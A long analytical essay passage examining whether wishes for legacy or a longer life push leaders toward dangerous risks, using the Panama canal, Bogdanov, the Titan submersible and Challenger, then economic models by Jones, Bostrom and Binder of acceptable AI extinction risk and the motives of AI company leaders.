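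Suez was fairly flat, but a ridge some 300 feet high crosses Panama. A canal with locks could run 80 to 100 feet above sea level, so the channel through the ridge would not have to be so deep. The sides of a deep cut must slope to keep them from collapsing, which means that the amount of digging grows roughly with the square of the depth. Raising the canal by 90 feet would make the cut 210 feet deep instead of 300, and

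210² / 300² = 0.49

so locks would save about half of the digging at the ridge.

Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, a senior French government engineer, presented a plan for a canal with locks to the congress, but it received almost no attention. According to KHL's *The Panama Canal*, de Lesseps had already chosen his route and plan, and held the congress partly to make them appear to have impartial scientific approval.

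Malaria and yellow fever killed many of the workers. Timewise Traveller's *Ferdinand de Lesseps* gives a death toll of 22,000, which is an estimate because many labourers died outside the company's hospitals. The company had spent about $287 million when it went into liquidation in 1889, and its shareholders lost their savings. Some workers would have died whichever plan de Lesseps chose, since nobody yet knew that mosquitoes spread the two diseases, but a plan with less digging would have needed fewer labourers or exposed them for fewer years.

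EBSCO's *Ferdinand de Lesseps* describes de Lesseps as uninterested in money and says that after Suez and before Panama, he planned a railway linking Paris, Moscow, Bombay and Peking. A wish to win glory or benefit humanity could explain why a celebrated man of 73 started again. It doesn't explain why he rejected locks, because a canal with locks would have made him just as famous. Fear of dying before he finished doesn't explain it either, because a canal with locks would have needed less digging.

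Overconfidence better explains Ferdinand de Lesseps's choice of a sea-level canal at Panama. Eminent engineers had doubted Suez too, and he had proved them wrong. He later reluctantly accepted locks and hired Gustave Eiffel to build them, but by then the company was running out of money. In 1893, when he was 87, a French court convicted him over the company's affairs.

### Bogdanov's blood exchanges

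Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian physician and an early rival of Lenin, is a much clearer example of someone who took a risk to live longer. In the 1920s, some Russians hoped science would abolish death. The philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, had taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its ancestors, and that people would have to settle other planets to make room for them. Later writers called this tradition cosmism. After the revolution, a small group called the Biocosmists demanded the right to live forever and to travel in space.

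Bogdanov was a Marxist and did not share Fedorov's plan to raise the dead, but he also hoped to extend life. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), published 20 years before a blood exchange killed him, Martians renew themselves by exchanging blood. The practice also had a political meaning for him, as a kind of comradeship in which each person shared their strengths with the other.

He later tested the idea on himself. According to *Interventions to restore appropriate immune function in the elderly*, he had up to 11 transfusions to find out whether young blood could rejuvenate an older person, and the 12th killed him in 1928. He was 54. The idea has since gained some support. By joining the circulations of young and old animals, researchers have found ways to improve age-related changes in the heart and in mental ability, although young blood did not reverse the shrinking of the thymus, an immune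 organ.

Doctors in 1928 knew the main blood groups but not the Rh factor, another common cause of bad reactions, so Bogdanov could not have known exactly how dangerous his experiments were. He also had other motives. The last person he exchanged blood with was a student with tuberculosis, whom he hoped to help. He also directed an institute that studied transfusion for ordinary medical use.

The student also took a risk, but he survived. Bogdanov's death shows that a person may risk their own life to lengthen it, as Bryan Johnson does more cautiously today, but not that such a person would risk the lives of strangers.

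### Rush and the Titan

Rush co-founded OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023, its Titan submersible imploded near the wreck with Rush at the controls. According to Fortune (2023), he had told a YouTuber in 2021, "I'd like to be remembered as an innovator." He added that people are remembered for the rules they break, a saying he attributed to General Douglas MacArthur.

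Rush was plainly stating a legacy motive, two years before the disaster. But he had chosen the Titan's unusual design years earlier and had already dismissed two senior employees who objected to its condition. He may have been giving a flattering explanation for decisions he had made for other reasons.

Deep-sea submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. The Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) gives financial reasons for this choice. Existing submersibles that could dive to 6,000 metres cost more than OceanGate could afford, and a light hull would be cheaper to transport. A sphere typically holds at most three people, but the Titan held five. On the last dive, Rush and an expert on the Titanic took two of the places. The other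 three were worth $750,000 at the full price of $250,000 each, whereas a three-person sphere would have left only one place to sell.

Rush received many warnings. In January 2018 David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said* reports that at a meeting the next day Rush answered, "I have no desire to die", and said the project was one of the safest things he would ever do. Jalopnik's *'No-One Is Dying' Said OceanGate Boss* adds that he mentioned his granddaughter and said he could find 50 reasons to call the project off "and we fail as a company".

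OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. When he complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, the company sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. In emails quoted by Fortune (2024), Lochridge wrote that he feared Rush would kill himself and others "in the quest to boost his ego". Lochridge had worked closely with Rush and wrote this long before the disaster, but after losing his job. He also blamed Rush's ego, which, as with narcissistic chief executives, isn't the same as a wish to be remembered after death.

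Stanley, who owned another submersible and admired Rush's daring, joined a test dive to 3,760 metres in April 2019 and heard cracks like gunshots from the hull. In emails to Rush, he said they were "like minded" about how far things could safely be pushed, but he warned that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down (*Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate*). Six weeks later, a pilot found a crack about four feet long.

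Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks, according to a former employee. OceanGate told customers it had cancelled the season because of problems with the support ship, and did not mention the crack. In July it fired the director of engineering, who had refused to approve dives to the Titanic.

The decision about a replacement hull is the best evidence that Rush's wish to be an innovator affected his judgement. An engineering director suggested titanium, but the chief operating officer replied that Rush would consider only carbon fibre for the hull's cylinder. Someone who just wanted a working submersible had good reason to reconsider carbon fibre after the first hull failed. Money is another possible explanation, since OceanGate reused the titanium ends from the first hull because new ones were too expensive.

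Rush's motives for opposing classing, in which an independent society inspects a vessel and certifies its design, are also ambiguous. In 2019 OceanGate wrote that approval often took several years and that explaining its innovations to outsiders was "anathema" to rapid innovation. A man who wanted to be remembered for breaking rules might well agree. But classing would also have cost money and delayed income the company badly needed. Rush obtained a captain's licence partly by claiming that the Titan measured 26 tons, though the Coast Guard later estimated 4. That looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation than to secure a legacy.

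### Why Rush kept diving

Engineers normally put full-scale models of such a hull through hundreds or thousands of pressure cycles. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate tested the second full-scale hull only four times in a pressure chamber, at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,875 to 4,250 metres. The tests showed that the hull could survive a few dives to the Titanic, but not how many. Rush relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage in time. At the 2018 meeting, according to a transcript released by the U.S. Coast Guard, he said they would "tell me way before it fails".

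On 15 July 2022, people aboard the Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its 80th dive. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the hull's layers of carbon fibre had started to separate after that dive and that the damage worsened after dive 82 (The Scuba News, *NTSB report confirms progressive hull damage and engineering failures in Titan implosion*, 2025). OceanGate's own sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure, but the company did not inspect the hull thoroughly or analyse the data properly. On the final dive, the hull failed about five seconds after a routine message from the crew reached the support ship.

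The U.S. Coast Guard found that Rush continued mainly because of "financial pressures, operational demands, and overconfidence". OceanGate had asked employees to go without pay for a while, and it could not afford refunds because it had already spent its customers' money. It left the Titan outdoors through much of a Canadian winter after receiving a quote of $1,750 for a protective cover, less than 1% of the price of one ticket.

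Rush lent OceanGate $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023. An owner who cared only about his wealth might have let the company close, so money can't explain everything. But Rush need not have been thinking about death. Many founders lend money to failing companies because they hope to recover what they have already invested, or because they can't bear to admit defeat.

Rush also doesn't fit the idea of a leader who endangers others to save himself. He piloted the Titan, and in December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. He probably believed his own assurances. If so, he misjudged the danger, and he may have been no more willing than other people to take risks he recognised. A wish to be remembered could have contributed to that mistake by making bad news harder to accept. The Canadian investigators discuss confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against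 what one already believes, but people can have that bias without wanting a legacy.

Whatever his motives were, Rush had unusual freedom to act on them. The Coast Guard found that he largely controlled what OceanGate's six-member board knew. A retired admiral on the board could not recall any member objecting at a meeting, and still regarded Rush as a hero. By 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering to stop the dives, as an earlier one had in 2019.

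### Challenger without a founder

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion. During that discussion, one manager told the head of engineering to think like a manager rather than an engineer.

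The Challenger managers' reasoning was much like Rush's. Earlier shuttles had come back with damaged seals, and managers had taken each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. They were also under pressure to keep to a schedule, and Thiokol had a valuable contract to protect. But none of them was a founder, and none was likely to become famous if the launch went well. People can ignore engineers for ordinary reasons, so Rush's decision to ignore his is not in itself evidence of an existential motive. Nor does Challenger show that he lacked one, since the same mistake can have different causes.

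### Smeaton's lighthouse

A wish to build something permanent can also make an engineer careful. In 1756 John Smeaton began building the third lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, off the south-west coast of England. A storm had destroyed the first in 1703 with its builder, Henry Winstanley, inside. According to a popular story, Winstanley had been so confident in his lighthouse that he wished to be in it during the greatest storm there ever was. The second lighthouse burned down in 1755.

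Smeaton later wrote that he had wanted his tower to last longer than an age or two, possibly for ever. He built it of stone, although many people thought only a timber building could survive there, and he cut the blocks to lock together. He also experimented with different kinds of lime to find a mortar that would set under water. The tower stayed in use until 1882, when a new lighthouse replaced it because the sea was wearing away the rock underneath.

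Smeaton was as much an innovator as Rush, but he wanted the tower itself to last, so he had to think about everything that might destroy it. He published his account in 1791, more than 30 years after finishing the tower, and may have made his motives sound nobler than they were. His career also depended on a reputation for sound work. Still, his example counts against any simple rule that people who build for posterity take more risks.

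### The projects that didn't fail

All three leaders in the main cases had ambitions that went far beyond money, but this is very weak evidence that such ambitions cause disasters. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who lead daring projects want a legacy, and this desire has no effect on safety. If ten of the projects end in disaster, about eight of their leaders will still have wanted a legacy. To learn whether the motive matters, researchers would need to know how common it is among leaders whose projects succeeded.

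The Suez Canal is one of those successes. De Lesseps led both canal projects and ignored expert doubts about both, but people remember his stubbornness at Suez as vision. Hindsight affects the evidence about Rush too, since his remark about being remembered attracted wide attention only after the Titan went missing. Journalists have much less reason to search old interviews with people whose submersibles came back safely.

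A few detailed cases can show how a motive might lead to harm and which other causes are enough to produce that harm without it, but not how often this happens or how much the motive adds to the danger. Studying people with similar ambitions in the same field would help answer those questions. The U.S. Coast Guard interviewed an explorer whose record dive in the Mariana Trench in 2012 reached 10,908 metres, nearly three times as deep as the Titanic. He told investigators that he would not dive at a site with a risk of entanglement unless he had at least a small robot ready to go down and assess the problem. OceanGate had no such robot at the Titanic when it lost contact with Rush.

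## How much risk would it be rational to take for a longer life?

By the simplest calculation, someone with 40 years left would gain by accepting up to a 97% chance of killing everyone, including themselves, if success meant living for 1,400 years. If they cared 3% less about each year than about the one before, the limit would fall to 44%. If they instead gave equal weight to a large enough number of people not yet born, it could fall to 1%. Economists and philosophers build such models to work out what people with particular values ought to do. The models can show how much risk a wish for a longer life would justify, but not what motivates any technology leader.

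### Why extra years count for more than extra money

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the wealth and health that AI might bring. An economics journal published the paper in 2024. In its simplest model, each year of using AI makes people richer but also carries a chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

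Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

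Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should eventually stop using AI, because as they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they should stop depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. With a risk aversion of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

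At a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is

7 − 1/c

where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average American's year is worth 6 points, and a year of infinite wealth would be worth 7. Nothing that money could buy would make a year more than a sixth better.

Extra years have no such ceiling. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change a person's chance of being alive. If someone has a 1% chance of dying this year from illness and a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, their chance of surviving the year depends only on the total, so a cure for the illness can offset the risk of the catastrophe.

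Jones then considers an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when people start to use it. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. In a more hopeful version, AI also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives society's risk cut-off in each case.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
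|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the increase comes from the extra years. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would still give a cut-off of about 26% at a risk aversion of 2.

Jones says that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. His formula implies a cut-off for the very rich, though he doesn't calculate it. Someone who consumes 100 times the American average already has 6.99 of the possible 7 points a year, so for faster growth alone they should accept only about a 0.05% risk of extinction, or one in 2,100. If AI would also halve their mortality, letting them live twice as long, the cut-off rises to 25%, close to the average person's 29%. The model leaves out power and glory, which a billionaire may still want more of.

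### Where the 97% comes from

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches much higher figures. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

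In his basic model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Launching raises existing people's life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, if

risk of extinction < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence, and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it.

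If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, so m₀ is 1/40. He assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That makes m₁ about 1/1,400. If life gets longer but no better, q₀ and q₁ cancel out, and the cut-off is

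1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

A smaller gain in years justifies less risk. If success added only 20 years, a person with 40 years left would have 60, and the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. An older person with 15 years left would have 35, and their cut-off would be higher, at 1 − 15/35, or 57%, because they have less to lose.

| Years left without superintelligence | Cut-off if success adds 20 years | Cut-off if success gives 1,400 years |
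|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 15 | 57% | 98.9% |

Age greatly affects how much risk is rational when the possible gain in lifespan is modest, but it hardly matters when the gain is enormous. A 25-year-old who expected to live for 1,400 years if a gamble succeeded would have nearly as much reason to take it as a 70-year-old.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which some readers of the paper questioned. A company's founder could count on being among the first to get it. With 40 years left and 20 to gain, the founder's cut-off is 33%. A stranger of the same age with a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment gains only two years on average, so the stranger's cut-off is 1 − 40/42, or about 5%. At any risk between those figures, the launch raises the founder's life expectancy and lowers the stranger's.

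### Discounting and diminishing value

The 97% figure treats the thousandth year of life as equal to the next one. Bostrom's later models drop this assumption. With a discount rate of 3%, meaning that people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, 1,400 years is worth about as much as 32.6 years starting now, and 40 years is worth 18.2. The cut-off becomes

1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%

One ordinary assumption therefore cuts the acceptable risk by more than half. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise to about 72%.

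People may also value extra life less when they already expect a lot of it. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubled their remaining lifespan and tails killed them. His main estimate of this effect, based on health economists' research, implies that a person would want about a 60% chance of winning before staking their life on doubling its value. Adding this effect to the discounting and the better quality of life lowers the cut-off to about 61%. Without the better quality of life, it would be about 35%.

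These figures are still far above Jones's 4.9%, which came from a model without longer lives, but not so far above his 29%. In both models, the prospect of a much longer life can justify risks that the prospect of wealth can't, though the models differ in how much longer that life might be.

### Launch now or wait?

Never launching is seldom the only alternative to launching now. Developers could wait while researchers made the system safer, but some people would die in the meantime. A person who wants to live as long as possible should wait as long as another year of safety work improves their chance of surviving the launch by more than the year itself endangers them. If r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, Bostrom's formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

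(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. According to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a person with 40 years left to live should wait 9.4 years. The best wait differs for people of other ages.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
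|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 15 | 2.5 years | 38% |

So age strongly affects when people should launch, though it has little effect on whether they should ever do so. The person with 15 years left would launch a decade earlier than the person with 60 years left, at almost three times the risk.

In the model, launching early is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If researchers remove half of the remaining risk every year, the person with 40 years left needs to wait only 3.9 years. If they remove just 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is best to launch immediately, at a 50% risk. That last result is sensitive to the discount rate, though, and with a 3% rate it is best to wait 29 years.

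If ageing could be treated without superintelligence, people would lose less by waiting to launch it. In the example above, someone whose remaining life expectancy rose from 40 years to 100 should wait about 17 years, until the risk had fallen to 8%. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine could make the best launch date much later. If research on ageing succeeds, a leader who funds it has a reason to be more patient about AI, even if fear of death is their only motive for pursuing both.

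### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom's best-known advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to quickly reach the point where they could deploy superintelligence, then pause before deploying it. He expects safety researchers to learn much faster once they have the finished system to examine, then more slowly again after they have solved the easier problems.

In Bostrom's examples, researchers with the finished system remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, which reduces it by about 30%, and then at 25% a year for the next year. At 5% a year, the slower rate he gives for work done beforehand, the same 30% reduction would take seven years. If the system is five years away and launching it now would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after it is finished is about nine months. If developers could have the system immediately, the best choice in his model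 would be to take it and pause for 1.3 years. People would then get the benefits about four and a half years sooner, at a risk of roughly 10.5% instead of 9.4%.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed the rates of that progress for illustration. It also depends on developers pausing. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to do extra safety work, but he says current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate. He warns that a badly run pause could move the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

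An impatient leader could easily follow the advice to move fast, which already suits them, and then skip the pause. They would have to keep their promise to pause when rivals are close behind and the goal is within reach. Bostrom himself notes that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions.

### What a selfish actor would accept

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which asks when a launch would give humanity the best chance of survival. Superintelligence might cause extinction, but it might also protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. If h is the yearly risk from those other threats and r is again the rate of safety progress, the launch should happen when its risk has fallen to

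h / (h + r)

If other threats carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait to launch until that risk falls to about 1%.

Binder points out that most people with power over the decision probably care more about their own survival than about humanity's. An individual is far more likely to die this year than humanity is to go extinct. For someone with a 2% chance of dying each year, h is 2%, and the formula gives a launch risk of 17%. This person need not be reckless or enjoy risk. They use the same formula as a planner who cares about all of humanity, but set h to their own annual risk of death instead of humanity's risk of extinction.

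The same reasoning applies to people who care most about the survival of their ideals, which resembles a legacy motive. Suppose a founder wants her company to last and thinks it has a 10% chance of failing each year. If a successful launch would make the company safe for good, she should launch even at a 50% risk. Companies are more fragile than people, so a founder who identifies with her company could rationally accept more risk than one who just wants to stay alive.

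Binder also found that safety research could backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of a launch from 20% to 10%. The selfish actor with a cut-off of 17% would have waited at 20% but launches at once at 10%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. Without the technique, everyone would have been safer for the time being.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal downside of taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future. It adds that competition can make the gamble more tempting, because a developer who expects a rival to launch an equally dangerous system anyway may think that holding back would save nobody.

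### People who don't exist yet

The most important objection to Bostrom's figures is that they leave out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that, if humanity survives, another 10 trillion people will each live for 100 years. A successful launch would give existing people a total of about 11 trillion extra years. Extinction would deprive future people of 1,000 trillion years. If all those years count equally, and superintelligence wouldn't lengthen the future lives, the cut-off falls from 97% to about 1%.

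Philosophers have long debated whether such people should count. A person-affecting view seems to allow parents to have a child whose life will be barely good, even if they could have waited and had a different child with a wonderful life. The first child has no complaint, since waiting would have meant never existing, and the other child never exists to complain. Many people find this conclusion unacceptable. Elliott's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* notes that philosophers have usually considered this problem the most serious objection to such views, but that a growing number accept the conclusion and others have devised versions that avoid it. The view has serious defenders, but it is a weak basis for risking everyone's future.

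Counting future people can favour taking more risk if AI would lengthen lives. When Jones gave more weight to the future, the cut-off for an AI that brought limitless wealth but didn't lengthen lives fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. But if the AI also halved mortality, the cut-off rose from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones compared using AI now with never using it. If people could build a safer AI in 50 years, nearly all future generations would still get their longer lives, and the delay would mainly hurt people alive today.

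Even slight concern for the future lengthens the wait considerably. One reader of Bostrom's paper tested what would happen if existing people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the earlier example with a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be part of a better one. A critic was puzzled that he had built a paper around it, and compared the view to that of someone willing to kill everyone in the way of a goal. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than about everyone who might ever live. The critic answered that caring less about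 future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the model assumes indifference to extinction. Bostrom then pointed out that he had worked out the consequences of counting future people in earlier papers, and said philosophers can usefully explore several positions.

Another reader pointed out that the basic model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But the survivors of that plan could rebuild, so anyone who cares about the future should consider the gamble even worse. Bostrom replied that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives. He also said it would be misleading to conclude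 from the model that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model shows only what would raise life expectancy. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own model and says that treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could lower the cut-offs.

### Children, consent and who decides

Existing people also care about each other. A grandmother with 15 years left might accept a 57% risk for 20 more years. If she cares equally about a grandchild with 75 years left, who would also gain 20, the two of them have 90 years to lose and 40 to gain, and her cut-off falls to

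1 − 90/130 = 31%

Bostrom accepts that such feelings would make old people more patient. But he argues that young people's love for their parents and grandparents would make the young less patient, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. That might be true across a whole population, but if only a few people made the decision, the result would depend on whether they happened to have grandchildren or ageing parents.

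In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that people care about much more than how many good years they get. They may want the world to continue after them, for example, or want to live in a world they understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström similarly thinks that if researchers asked ordinary people what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in order to live to 1,000, most would reject even 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to risk their lives anyway on the grounds that they are confused about what is good for them.

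Häggström's strongest complaint is that "Bostrom says not a word about consent". A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making that choice for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

Bostrom partly answered a similar objection in the online discussion. He said researchers can study how a choice would affect people without settling who ought to make it, just as doctors can explain an operation's risks and leave the decision to the patient. He also expects that the real decision will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a company to act on the result.

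Bostrom concludes from his calculation that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Whoever chooses a single date for everyone therefore imposes on some people a risk that is too high by their own standards, which is why permission matters. Bostrom adds that a policy which gave extra weight to the worst-off would favour speed. But a rich founder of 75 who wanted to hurry would also benefit from that argument, and could present a personal deadline as concern for the sick.

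### Do older people want superintelligence sooner?

If people followed Bostrom's model, the oldest would usually be the most impatient. In the earlier example, a person who wanted only to live longer should launch at a risk of about 48% with ten years left, but 19% with 40 years left. Public positions on AI don't fit this pattern well. Geoffrey Hinton, who is in his late seventies, and Yoshua Bengio, who is in his early sixties, did much of the early research behind modern AI. Both urge more caution, though they are older than most heads of leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who are in their early forties. Häggström, who is 58, calls the push for speed abhorrent. Larry Ellison, who is in his eighties and hopes that AI will advance longevity research, fits the prediction better.

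The views of a few famous people can't refute the prediction, because these people differ in much more than age. The prediction applies to people who agree about the danger, but Hinton may think the risk is higher than Altman does. Company heads also have money, influence and reputations at stake. People who want to go faster may be more likely to start AI companies, while worried scientists leave or never join. Bostrom acknowledges that stated preferences may not follow his model for several such reasons, including love of grandchildren and the pursuit of glory.

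The public positions count against the simple explanation that people favour faster AI mainly because they have little time left to live. A better test would be to survey people of different ages who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and how much it could lengthen their lives, and ask when they would launch it. The survey would also need questions about children, health and money. Even if older people chose earlier dates, that would show only that ordinary people's preferences resemble the model, and a particular 75-year-old founder might still be hurrying to beat a rival.

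## Do these motives explain the decisions of AI company leaders?

The emails and testimony about OpenAI's early years are mostly about Google, money and who would be in charge. Death came up when Elon Musk's co-founders asked who would control the company after he died. Fear of death therefore explains little about AI leaders' known decisions. A wish for glory may explain more, since these leaders fought hard over who would lead, but people also fight for control because they want power or distrust each other.

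### Building what they fear

Several AI company leaders have said their technology could end humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, collect such statements in *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It). Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

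Yudkowsky and Soares compare Amodei's range with the standard for bridges, which engineers design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in 50 years. His range is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher. The comparison shows how far AI has departed from normal engineering. But a bridge company can usually prevent the danger by not building the bridge, whereas Amodei thinks other companies would build AI even if his didn't.

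Altman's record is evidence against the simpler, cynical explanation that the warnings are advertising. His warning was public before OpenAI existed, and If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* notes that he left extinction out when he listed AI's risks to Congress in 2023. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to sell AI, it would be odd to omit it at a widely reported hearing.

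### The critics' case

Torres, who believes that Peter Thiel wants a new species to take over the world, makes a similar argument about AI companies in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres regards Altman and Amodei as products of this movement. Torres thinks both men seem to believe that only a superintelligence could let them upload their minds and colonise the universe. In Torres's view, they don't ask the public because they don't care what it wants.

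As evidence, Torres cites an article in which Amodei wrote that AI might "someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres also cites Altman's view that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and notes that Altman joined Nectome's waiting list for brain preservation. These examples show that both men take transhumanist ideas seriously, but not that either would have made different decisions without those ideas.

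An ideology also differs from a fear of death. A transhumanist could be content for uploading to arrive in 2150, while a person who dreads dying needs it within their lifetime. Amodei's "someday" has no such deadline. An ideology can also make people reckless even if they don't fear death at all. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that when he asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. If Musk remembers this correctly, Page accepted a future in which he would be dead too. Page might still have seen the machines as descendants who would carry something of him forward, but nothing in Musk's account suggests that this was his reason.

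Torres's complaint about consent doesn't depend on anyone's motive. In 2016 Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board, but this never happened. Torres calls Altman's statement an outright lie. Altman may instead have meant it and dropped the idea when it became inconvenient, but the public would still have had just as little say.

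### Less exotic reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares have spoken to many of the founders of these companies and, as fierce critics, have no reason to flatter them. They don't list fear of death among the reasons for joining the race. They describe engineers who think everyone will probably die whatever they do, and who would like a large salary and important friends in the meantime. But they put more weight on optimism and habit. They say researchers get used to exchanging estimates of the chance of doom, and founders become attached to a hopeful idea that makes the problem look easy. Many can also say the world might end without picturing the death of anyone they know. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people who felt the danger more keenly didn't start AI companies. They admit that much of this is guesswork.

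Amodei would object to being grouped with the fatalists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lead others to copy its methods, making the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

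The theory may be right or wrong depending on two numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If its methods spread and cut the risk by a fifth, the chance falls to 16%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and hurrying raises the risk by a quarter, the chance becomes

16% × 1.25 = 20%

and the company has made nobody safer. A founder who badly wants to build AI will find it easy to believe in the larger benefit and the smaller harm.

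National rivalry is another common reason. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many researchers adopted this argument late, because people weren't making it when OpenAI began. They are partly right, since Altman's first email to Musk about starting an AI project mentions Google but not China. But the worry isn't just a recent excuse, because Musk raised China in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.

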